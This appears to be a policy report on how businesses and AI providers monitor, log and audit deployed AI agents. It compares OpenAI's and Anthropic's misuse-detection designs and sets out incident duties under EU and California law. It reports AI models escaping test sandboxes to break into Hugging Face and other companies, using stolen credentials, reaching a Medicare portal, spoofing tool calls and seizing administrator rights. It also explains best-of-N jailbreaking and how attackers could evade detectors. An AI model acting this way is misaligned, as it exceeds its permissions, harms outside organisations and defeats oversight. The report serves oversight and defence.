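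OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding its model's raw reasoning from customers: user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. The campaigns to copy Claude make the competitive reason easy to understand. The monitoring argument is that if customers read the raw reasoning, OpenAI would have to train the model to keep it presentable, and the reasoning might then stop revealing what the model was doing. Anthropic said that it shows summaries to prevent misuse.

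The hospital group loses less than it might seem. Reed and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of its reasoning can be plausible without necessarily being true. The reasoning behind PA-77310 might have read "the authorisation is on file", which was false. The billing manager found the cause by comparing data, which she would have had to do anyway.

Still, the reasoning can contain the first sign of a deliberate attempt to get round a rule, and under this arrangement only the provider can look for that sign. One compromise would be to let an independent investigator read the reasoning for specific requests after a serious incident. The provider would need to have kept the text, which it won't have for a customer with zero data retention.

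Deployers can't see exactly what triggers a provider's safety classifiers, because an attacker could use the same information to avoid them. But the provider can tell a deployer that a classifier blocked a request, and roughly why, without revealing the threshold. Otherwise the deployer may spend hours looking for a fault in its own network.

### Tools that mark their supplier's own work

In the case of the wrong payment, the program that dropped the authorisation field also wrote the log. A software company could have left the copy of the data sent to the model out of that log, either to hide its mistake or because it never thought to include it. The provider of a hosted agent has the same conflict of interest, since its log may be the main evidence in a claim against it.

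Kainan and Hershman explain that a valid digital signature proves who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is complete or true. The agent itself may also create false entries. They cite the independent review of the Hugging Face break-in, which found "tool-call spoofing" in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Those agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests, so the rate for a billing agent is probably much lower, but the finding is a good reason to keep some records that the agent can't influence.

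A deployer can check an agent's log against records from an outside tool, such as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the outside world and records everything that passes between them. For example, if a proxy counted 5,000 insurance claims submitted by a hospital's agent in a week and the agent's log showed 4,997, the hospital would have three claims to look into. Insurers' receipts offer a similar check and cost nothing.

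Outside tools have drawbacks too. Another company may be able to read patients' diagnoses, and somebody has to pay that company. A proxy on the hospital's network also can't monitor what happens inside an agent that the provider runs on its own servers. The people who recommend such tools may be selling them. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and checking program code, and their paper describes their system's components but doesn't report how they work in practice.

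Open formats are cheaper than a second monitoring company and solve part of the problem. If the software company exports its log in a published format, the hospital can analyse it with any compatible tool, combine it with other logs and keep using it after changing supplier. Kainan and Hershman build on in-toto, an existing open format for signed statements about how software was made. Another proposal, TRACE, links the model's identity, the policy in force and a fingerprint of the tool requests, but it's still a draft.

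For the claims agent, the software company's log in an open format, compared monthly with insurers' receipts, would be enough. A triage tool justifies a separate recorder because a missing record could conceal an injury. The hospital shouldn't rely in either case on the provider's own search for misuse, which is meant to find customers who break the rules and wouldn't detect a wrong billing code.

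### What the price should include

Anthropic says that individual and team plans don't include the audit tools because such use doesn't require them. That's true for someone planning a holiday with Claude, but less convincing for a rural clinic with eight employees. The clinic handles the same kinds of medical data as a large hospital and is the customer least able to build its own tools.

Microsoft's experience with email is a useful precedent. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China got into US government email accounts. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid for a licence with detailed logs, which cheaper licences didn't include. After criticism, Microsoft gave more customers those logs at no extra charge and extended the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days.

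A reasonable rule is that the basic price should include whatever a deployer needs to carry out its duties. For an agent whose actions affect other people's money or health, that means permission limits, a complete log that can be exported, a way to hold actions for approval, a stop control, and notice of model updates. The supplier needs most of these for its own testing, so the extra cost per customer should be small. It can fairly charge more for things whose cost grows with use or that only large organisations want, such as ten years of storage, custom dashboards or a connection to the company's sign-in system.

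Including logs in the standard price probably raises it slightly for customers who never open one, and suppliers may object to this. But if logs cost extra, some customers who decline them will later have to explain a wrong payment, and the supplier will also have to investigate it without a log.

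## Detecting misuse when the deployer holds the data

The hospital group keeps its log to catch bad claims. The model's provider can't read that log, and it is looking for rarer misuse, such as a thief, a customer or a runaway agent using its model to break into computer networks. Some of this misuse is visible only across many requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A student could ask either question, but together they might be the start of a break-in.

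Somebody has to store the first question until the second arrives to connect the two. Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a provider store their questions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that when a business hires another company to store sensitive data, it has to notify all its customers, update contracts and satisfy its own rules on storage and audits. Many businesses must also follow rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

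### Zero data retention and single-request checks

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider keeps neither the request nor the reply. Its computers still have to process each request to answer it, and they can run a classifier on it at the same time.

Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images its systems flag and has people review them. OpenAI may also leave encrypted working data on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts. ZDR doesn't cover every feature either. If a hospital with ZDR uploads patient letters through OpenAI's file service, they stay there until somebody deletes them or they reach an expiry date the hospital has set.

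A classifier that checks each request without considering earlier ones can block most attempts and still fail against a persistent attacker. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker rewords a blocked request until one version gets through. If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts and the attacker tries 200 wordings, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, assuming the attempts are independent.

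The provider could stop this attacker by counting blocked requests, without keeping any text. Counting doesn't help with Houze's example, because neither question is suspicious enough to block. It also fails when a thief uses a stolen key to send requests that each look ordinary. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions a more elaborate case from Anthropic's September threat report, an operation against roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A helper agent given one small task may produce nothing worth blocking.

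Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. The providers' designs differ mainly in who keeps that information and who may look at it.

### Anthropic's 30-day retention

Anthropic's first approach was to store customers' prompts and outputs. From June 2026, business customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to accept 30 days' storage, even if their existing contracts promised ZDR. Automated systems then looked for patterns across sessions and accounts. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic-approved reviewers could read flagged content through a logged process. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS stores and reviews the content.

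This design gives the reviewer the most information. If the system flags a request for exploit code, the reviewer can read the preceding conversations and see whether the user mentioned a contract with the server's owner.

Anthropic also lost customers because of the rule. In its August risk report, the company had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test for AI models, refused to test it because Anthropic would have kept the secret test questions.

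Anthropic says it wanted the data for security and never trains on enterprise data without explicit permission. Its argument for keeping data for some time is sound, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes that the company never explained why it chose 30 days. An attacker who waits five weeks between steps would escape detection that relies on 30 days of data, while a week of data might be enough to detect misuse of most stolen keys.

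### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. In the version for ZDR customers, it works like this:

1. The customer sets up storage that it controls, and its prompts and replies stay there.
2. OpenAI's automated system analyses related interactions in that storage.
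3. If it finds a likely risk, it sends OpenAI a safety signal, a short notice that gives the type and severity of the suspected misuse. The customer receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account.
5. The customer looks up the conversations in its own systems. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant content.

In a second version, OpenAI stores the content encrypted on its own servers. In the August preview, OpenAI promised that the customer would control the keys and that its staff wouldn't have a copy. OpenAI now calls this version Private Retention in its API documentation, where it excludes the content from human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review.

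OpenAI's documentation also describes a setting called Safety Retention, which weakens the promise that nobody at OpenAI will read a customer's data. OpenAI may withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from a particular customer for particular models if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify the customer in writing, and can then store what its classifiers flag and have people read it. A provider needs some power of this kind, but a hospital that chose ZDR because no outsider is allowed to read its records should know about it.

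OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper at the same time. By late November, its API documentation listed both versions as settings for approved customers and cited an appendix of the white paper for details of Private Retention. According to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, OpenAI is also testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and replies from the company even during processing.

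### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in September 2026 and opened a public beta on 23 November. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR. EFS keeps the 30-day requirement but moves the data into the customer's own cloud storage:

1. Claude answers a request, and the system writes an encrypted safety record to the customer's storage. It then promptly deletes its temporary copies.
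2. Automated software scans a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons, stolen credentials, or an agent that goes beyond its instructions. Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, described occasional 15-minute scans to Metz.
3. When the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts. The case contains no prompts or replies.
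4. The customer's security team fetches the case and reviews the transcripts. Anthropic gets an alert too, but not the content.
5. The team reports its conclusion to Anthropic. On Anthropic's own platform it has seven calendar days, according to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the detection software, and the data never leaves its environment. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come.

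The fourth step is difficult because the customer's own staff can't read the safety records directly, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which cites Anthropic's documentation. The article also reports that the records may include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and replies. This may explain the restriction, since Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of the reasoning. The security team would then have to use the transcript numbers to find the conversations in its own logs. If the customer keeps no logs, the team would know that transcript 7731 was suspicious but couldn't read it.

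The two companies' designs compare as follows:

| | 30-day retention | PSP with customer storage | PSP with OpenAI storage | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | Anthropic's servers; AWS's on Bedrock | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | The customer's cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | In effect, the company that stores it | The customer | The customer, according to the preview | The customer |
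| What the detector reads | Content across sessions and accounts | Related interactions | Related interactions | A rolling window of safety records |
| What the provider learns | Everything its reviewers open; on Bedrock, AWS keeps this | Type and severity | Type and severity | An alert and monitoring data, without content |
| Who reviews a flag | Reviewers at Anthropic or AWS | The customer | The customer | The customer, which reports back |
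| Who can act | Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI, on the signal; the customer, against its own users | The same | The customer, against its own users; Anthropic or the cloud company, under their policies |

Customers who hold the encryption keys still have to let the detector use them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" is a different promise from "our systems can't see it", because software has to decrypt the content to scan it. The customer can, however, set who may use the keys, check the audit log for unexpected access, and withdraw permission if it no longer trusts the arrangement.

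Customers can't simply decline monitoring and keep access to the strongest models. Anthropic still requires data from its Mythos and Fable models to be stored for 30 days, wherever it is held. OpenAI generally requires API projects that use ZDR to adopt PSP for Daybreak. Similarly, Anthropic's programme for security work normally requires human review of flags. It makes sense to monitor customers in these two programmes more closely, because the provider has relaxed the safeguards that would otherwise block their requests.

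### What the banks and other customers asked for

Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers. Among them were members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Eight of its members spent months on four questions:

- Who holds the data?
- Who holds the keys?
- What can automated review see?
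- When may a human look?

The customers mostly accepted the need for monitoring, which banks already do to catch dishonest employees. They objected to having another company store their data, and they wanted their own staff to review alerts because their staff already had the training and clearance. They were also unsure whether Anthropic's automated monitoring would meet their regulators' standards. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said the bank got the arrangement it had asked for, in which it kept the logs in its own environment under its own keys and Anthropic ran the detection.

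Help Net Security points out that these were large, self-selected buyers. A bank has a security team that works overnight, but a rural clinic would have to find someone to run the storage, manage the keys and respond to alerts. The bank chiefs' endorsements are good evidence that EFS solves a problem for banks, but they are little evidence that it would suit a clinic, and they don't show how much misuse the detector catches.

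Hospitals may get less from EFS than the banks do, although Anthropic consulted healthcare companies. According to Abdullahi, the system doesn't cover workspaces in HIPAA mode, the setting for US patient data. It also excludes uploaded files, batch results, code-execution containers and the sessions of agents that Anthropic runs. A hospital supplier that uses Claude through Bedrock may be better off, because AWS runs the system there. OpenAI lets customers with its health-data agreement send patient data to eligible services under Private Retention, even though OpenAI stores the data.

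Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data. At the 20 kilobytes per request assumed earlier, 30 days of the claims agent's requests would take up about 1.7 gigabytes, which costs a few cents a month to store. Paying staff to read the alerts costs more.

### About 1,000 false alarms for nine real cases

Take a large deployer with 1,000,000 sessions a month, 10 of which are serious misuse. Its detector catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions. (These rates are assumptions, because neither company's announcement gives real ones.)

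The detector raises nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, because it wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless sessions. Fewer than 1% of the alerts are therefore real, even though the detector correctly clears 99.9% of harmless sessions. Reviewing all 1,009 alerts at 10 minutes each takes 168 hours, about a month of full-time work for one person.

| Detector | Alerts a month | Real cases | Hours of review |
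|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 1,009 | 9 | 168 |
| Catches all 10 cases | 1,010 | 10 | 168 |
| Wrongly flags only 0.01% | 109 | 9 | 18 |

Reducing false alarms saves far more work than improving detection, though a missed case might be one that shuts down a hospital. A provider could reduce alerts by grouping related sessions into one case. It could also raise the threshold for an alert, but would then miss more misuse.

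The provider or the cloud company pays for those 168 hours of review under 30-day retention, while the customer pays under PSP and EFS. Gogia describes this as moving the burden of investigation rather than removing it. At $60 an hour, the review costs about $10,000 a month, or $1,100 for each real case. A bank will be willing to pay that to find a stolen key, but it also has to review about 235 alerts a week, and a seven-day deadline leaves little slack when a reviewer is on holiday.

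At the same rates, the hospital group with the claims agent would have fewer alerts to review but might review them less well. If it runs one session per claim, about 21,700 a month, it gets 22 false alarms a month and one real alert every five months. By the time a real alert arrives, the reviewer will have dismissed about 110 false alarms and may dismiss the real one too.

A provider's reviewers see cases from thousands of customers, so they will recognise a new attack method sooner than a single customer's reviewers. But a customer's reviewers know what their own organisation is doing. If its security team planned a test for Tuesday night, they can clear the 40 alerts it caused in a minute. A provider could combine both kinds of knowledge by sending each alert with a description of similar attacks seen at other customers, leaving out anything that identifies those customers.

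### A careless employee and a stolen account

Customer-side review works best when the customer wants to stop the misuse. For example, a hospital's IT technician might tell an agent to fix a broken connection to an insurer "whatever it takes", and the agent might try several passwords it found in old files. The hospital's security team could see the alert, ask the technician what happened and restrict the agent's permissions without anyone outside the hospital having to read the files.

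If the provider sees only "attempted unauthorised access, high severity", it can't distinguish this from an attack and might suspend the account before the hospital can explain. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had said little about how PSP would handle false positives, beyond the customer's option to share information and appeal. The provider should ask the customer first when the signal is moderate, but if an attack is ongoing, it may have to block the requests before asking.

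Customer-side review also works well for stolen accounts, at least if somebody responds quickly. For example, a thief might use an accountant's key at three in the morning to ask for help with hacking tools. The detector flags the requests because they don't fit the account's history, and the company can confirm within minutes that the accountant didn't send them. A provider would need days to establish that from the text alone.

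If the same thief also took over the company's cloud account, he might delete the alert or the stored conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI each get their own signal under these designs, so some warning would remain. But if the provider waits seven days for the customer's answer, the thief could keep using the key in the meantime. The alert should therefore go to a named person through a second channel, such as a phone call, and the customer should agree beforehand that the provider may block a key without waiting for a reply.

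### A dishonest deployer

Customer-side review is much weaker when the deployer itself is misusing the system. Suppose the penetration-testing firm in Leeds starts breaking into networks without their owners' permission. The detector flags the attacks and sends the cases to the firm's own security team, which reports that the client had authorised everything. The team also learns which sessions the detector flagged, so it can disguise the next ones.

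The provider still has the signals and the replies. A firm that dismisses all 40 of the serious alerts it receives in a month may be misusing the system, or it may be an honest firm that tests hospital networks for a living. The provider can't tell which without seeing some content or asking the firm for its clients' written permission. The old 30-day retention is clearly better here, because a reviewer can read what the firm asked for and contact the owner of the network.

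OpenAI's Safety Retention would allow human review of such a firm's flagged content in future. But OpenAI has to notify the firm first, and an abuser, once notified, can move to another provider. Notice is fair to honest customers, so the best compromise may be for firms to agree at the start that an independent reviewer can demand the stored conversations behind particular alerts. A firm that refused, or whose records had disappeared, would lose access.

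This works only if the records are complete. A deployer that controls its own storage might delete some of them or cut the detector off, so the provider should at least compare the number of requests it answered with the number of records the detector could read. The evidence is also moving further from the provider. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced on 2 December that customers could run Claude in their own data centres. This improves privacy for all customers, including dishonest ones.

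### One campaign across several deployers

An attacker can also spread a campaign over several companies' accounts, so that no company sees enough to worry about. Say he has stolen keys from five firms. He uses the first to research a target's software, the second to write part of an exploit, and the others to write phishing emails, test the exploit and sort the stolen files. If each firm's detector raises an alert only after ten suspicious steps, a campaign of 20 steps, four at each firm, won't trigger any alerts.

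A provider that stores every customer's content can put the 20 steps together. Anthropic argued for retention partly because it wanted to correlate data "across time and accounts". OpenAI also lists coordination across accounts among the risks PSP should find. But neither company said in its announcement whether a detector that reads one customer's storage can combine its findings with another customer's data. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, EFS keeps each cloud company's data inside that company's environment, so a campaign split between the two would be even harder to detect.

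A provider that doesn't keep conversations can often still see shared network addresses and payment patterns, which helped Anthropic trace the copying campaigns of early 2026. A careful attacker with five stolen keys might leave neither clue, because the victims pay the bills and the attacker can use a different network for each key.

Each detector could send the provider coded versions of a few technical details, such as the address of a server under attack. If the same code arrived from five customers within a week, the provider could alert all five without reading their conversations. However, this would take information out of the customer's environment, where PSP and EFS are meant to keep it. Someone could also guess common addresses and compute their codes to find a match, so the provider would have to restrict who could see the codes. Customers might accept sharing codes for confirmed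 attack servers but not for every web address their staff mention.

None of these designs connects an attacker's use of Claude with his use of an OpenAI model. Only the providers could do that, by sharing their own signals.

### What outsiders would need to see

One criticism in the comparison of the two policies, published before either system was widely available, was that businesses had to decide whether to trust the designs based on press releases. The November documentation answers some of the comparison's questions, such as which features EFS covers, but not the most important ones. Customers still can't learn from the announcements how much misuse the detector catches, how many innocent sessions it flags or how long its rolling window is.

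The false-alarm rate is easier to publish, because customers report their conclusions to Anthropic. If 100 customers reviewed 5,000 alerts and found 4,900 harmless, Anthropic could publish the false-alarm rate for each type of harm without naming any customer. It should independently check a sample of the alerts, since a dishonest customer could report every alert as harmless.

Missed misuse is harder to measure. If 10 sessions in a million contain misuse and the detector catches 90% of them, it misses one session in a million. A team that read 100,000 unflagged sessions would probably find no misuse. The practical way to measure the detection rate is to plant fake attacks. With the provider's consent, an outside firm could run 30 simulated campaigns through real customers' accounts, including some that spread over several companies or wait several weeks between steps. If the detector caught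 27, its true detection rate for attacks of that kind would probably be between 73% and 98%.

Outsiders would also need proof that the detector does only what its provider claims. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy-preserving infrastructure team, suggests methods including encryption and remote attestation. With remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, and the customer can check the signature before releasing a key. An auditor could examine the detector once and publish a fingerprint of the approved version, so that customers could refuse any other version.

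Providers need to update detectors quickly when attackers change their methods. Waiting three weeks for an auditor to approve each update would give attackers that long to use the new methods, but letting the provider install anything immediately would mean the customer again had to trust the provider's word. Tetali lists software updates among the open problems, along with appeals, incidents and which parts of the system users have to trust. An emergency update could take effect immediately and expire after a few days unless an auditor approved it.

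An independent audit matters even more when one company does several jobs. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model and the misuse detector, and often stores the customer's records. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout says that organisations in that position need ways to test whether the controls work as intended.

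Providers can't publish everything, because attackers could exploit details such as the exact threshold for an alert, but that doesn't justify withholding test results. Anthropic published its case for an earlier set of safeguards in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), after removing commercial secrets and details that could help attackers. A similar report on EFS or PSP could give the test results and list every field in a safety signal, while an auditor read the full version.

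It should also state how often people at the provider or cloud company read customers' content, and under which exception. A hospital could tolerate two court-ordered cases a year, but it would want to know if there were 2,000 cases.

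## Warning, suspending and reporting when something goes wrong

The billing manager has found 24 claims with invented authorisation numbers and stopped the agent from filing more claims of that kind. She still has to tell the software company and the insurers, and somebody has to decide when the agent may start again. A hospital that has just learned of a stolen account faces the same questions and has less time. The companies involved can agree on a procedure much more easily before they need it.

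### From first alert to closure

In the claims case, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Preserve the evidence. The billing manager exports the log of every claim since 9 November and asks her suppliers to keep their records too. If the company that runs the model stores prompts for 30 days, it will start deleting the relevant ones on 9 December.
2. Contain the damage. She has stopped new claims that need an authorisation, and now holds the ones waiting in the queue.
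3. Decide whose fault is likely. This only has to be good enough to show who should act next. Here the program dropped a blank field and the model filled the gap with an invented number, so the software company should act first.
4. Tell the other party. She sends the software company both copies of the data. It tells the model's provider and its other 49 hospitals, which may have the same faulty version.
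5. Warn affected outsiders. Insurers have paid claims they might have refused. If any of the money came from Medicare, US law gives the hospital group 60 days from identifying the overpayment to report and return it, with some extra time to investigate.
6. Report to the authorities, if the law requires it.
7. Correct the fault. The software company restores the blank field, blocks any authorisation number that isn't in the patient's record, and repeats the certificate's tests on the new version.
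8. Restore the service in stages. A clerk might check each of the first 100 claims. The hospital group can close the incident once the insurers have their money back and the certificate covers the new version.

The order can change. If an agent is attacking somebody's network, stopping it comes before copying the logs.

Who should lead each step depends on the cause. A sensible division would be:

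| Step | The model is at fault | The deployer's configuration is at fault | A malicious user is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Deployer and provider, each for its own records | Deployer | Deployer; provider, if it suspects the deployer itself |
| Contain | Provider, by withdrawing the version; deployer, by stopping its agent in the meantime | Deployer | Deployer, by blocking the user; provider, if the deployer is slow or a suspect |
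| Decide likely fault | Provider, with the deployer's logs | Deployer, with the integrator's help | Deployer; an outside investigator, if the deployer is a suspect |
| Tell the other party | Provider tells every deployer that uses the version | Deployer tells the integrator and the provider | Whoever notices first |
| Warn outsiders | Deployer, with facts from the provider | Deployer | Deployer; provider, if the deployer won't |
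| Report to authorities | Provider | Deployer; also the provider, for a high-risk system in the EU | Deployer, to the police; provider, where the law requires it |
| Correct | Provider | Deployer or integrator | Deployer, by closing the gap the user exploited |
| Restore | Deployer, after new tests | Deployer, after new tests | Deployer, for the user's colleagues; provider, for the account |

In the first hour of an incident, nobody knows which column applies. The deployer should normally act first because it can stop its own agent fastest and knows whom the agent has affected. A deployer that may itself be at fault is an exception, because it shouldn't be the only one holding the evidence.

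A court may want evidence about an incident years later. Forkast reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, state attorneys general formally warned OpenAI that it could face sanctions if it failed to preserve documents. They wanted records on pre-release models, safety policies and testing procedures. They also asked about earlier incidents in which models had used public credentials and left notes for future versions. A company that keeps deleting records on its usual schedule after such a warning will find it hard to show that it acted properly, even if it did.

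### What the EU's AI Act requires

Three articles of the AI Act require parts of this procedure for high-risk systems. Suppose an ambulance service in Lyon buys a tool that ranks emergency calls, a use Annex III also lists.

Article 72 requires the provider to keep monitoring the tool after the sale by collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its lifetime. This monitoring must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The provider will need the ambulance service's help, because only the service knows whether a call the tool ranked low turned out to be a heart attack.

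Under Article 26(5), the deployer has a duty to inform as well as duties to monitor and suspend. The ambulance service must pass relevant information to the provider. If it suspends the tool because using it as instructed could put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for such products) without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

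A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights also counts. Under Article 73, the provider must report it to the authority as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or probably did. There are also outer limits:

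| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure seriously and irreversibly disrupted, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |
| Death | 10 days after awareness |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after awareness |

The reporting deadline can also run from when the deployer learns of the incident. If a patient dies and the ambulance service waits eight days before calling the provider, the provider may have only two days left to report. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

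The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the tool in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who fixes the fault before then could break this rule by accident. The provider should at least keep an exact copy of the faulty version.

For AI in medical devices, Article 73 limits serious-incident reports to breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own reporting rules for deaths and injuries. Incidents involving a hospital's triage tool may therefore fall under a different reporting procedure from those involving the ambulance service's tool, although both tools rank patients by urgency.

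None of this binds the ambulance service yet, because the three articles depend on the high-risk rules, which have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice for these models allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

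All these rules fit sudden events better than gradual failures. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money over the month. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. No single sale would count as a serious incident. A billing agent could lose a hospital far more by entering one wrong code after another. Contracts therefore need their own thresholds, such as the 6% rejection rate that voids the claims agent's certificate.

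### California's reporting law

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law does not require a hospital that only uses a model to make these reports.

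The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent could therefore break into a company's network and steal its data without the developer having to report it under this law. That seems too narrow, because a regulator would want to know about such a break-in before a later one injures somebody.

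### Three failures in 2026

#### Tests that reached real companies

AI companies test whether their models can hack by having them attack imitation networks, which should have no connection to the internet. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield explain in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that a contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. Nobody noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face.

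ITPro named the testing firm Irregular as the source of "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Hugging Face attack, which also involved a failed test that summer, began in OpenAI's own research network rather than a contractor's environment.

In Anthropic's case, the contractor failed in its duty to isolate the test, and both companies failed in their duty to monitor the models closely enough to see that they had left it. The builder and the operator were already separate companies, but that alone didn't prevent the break-ins. It may even have made them harder to notice, since each company could assume that the other was watching.

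A simple check before each test would have been more useful. Someone who didn't build the test environment would try to reach an outside website from inside it, and the test would start only if the attempt failed. The contract should also name one person who watches the traffic and can stop the test. Developers who use the same testing firm are all exposed to its mistakes, but the first to discover one can warn the others the same day.

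#### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing models in its own network when they got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, partly by using stolen credentials. According to KQED, OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report and *Fortune*'s coverage. OpenAI says it had also noticed suspicious activity, but for a week after the attack ended, Hugging Face was dealing with an unidentified intruder.

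OpenAI both built and ran the models, so it was responsible for containing them and for warning the victim. It failed to contain them and was slow to establish that it needed to warn the victim. A separate operator might have helped a little, because it would have had less interest in finishing the test and a contractual duty to tell OpenAI when something looked wrong. But the models got out through a flaw nobody knew about, which another company could easily have missed too. Sending an unreleased model to an outside operator also creates a second place from which it can escape or be stolen. A better remedy would be a monitoring team that doesn't answer to the researchers running the test and can stop it without asking them.

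#### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents also gained access to a government's Medicare portal in June 2026. OpenAI notified that government on 10 September, at least 72 days later.

If OpenAI knew about the access in June, it waited far too long to warn the portal's owner. If it found out only in September, its monitoring had missed the access for most of the summer. Either way, the owner lost time in which it could have changed passwords and checked what the agents had read. A separate operator would have shortened the delay only if it had kept its own log and had its own duty to warn outsiders. Otherwise, each company would have had a reason to let the other make the embarrassing disclosure.

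In 2026, OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them, as Reuters reported in Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. On 16 September OpenAI published a new disclosure framework, promising to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". A fixed deadline would be stronger. A company could promise to warn a system's owner within 72 hours of discovering that its agents have entered the system, even if it doesn't yet understand the cause.

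Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That argument is convincing for Anthropic's three break-ins, which nobody had noticed, but weaker for Hugging Face, whose own security team spotted the attack. Even a victim that notices an attack, though, usually can't tell whose agent was responsible, so it depends on the developer to disclose it. Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would set up licensed verification organisations of the kind promoted by Fathom, which Freedman runs.

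### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California became the first state to sue OpenAI over these cyberattacks. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

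According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the complaint also describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. It alleges that some agents gained administrator rights over critical parts of OpenAI's own systems.

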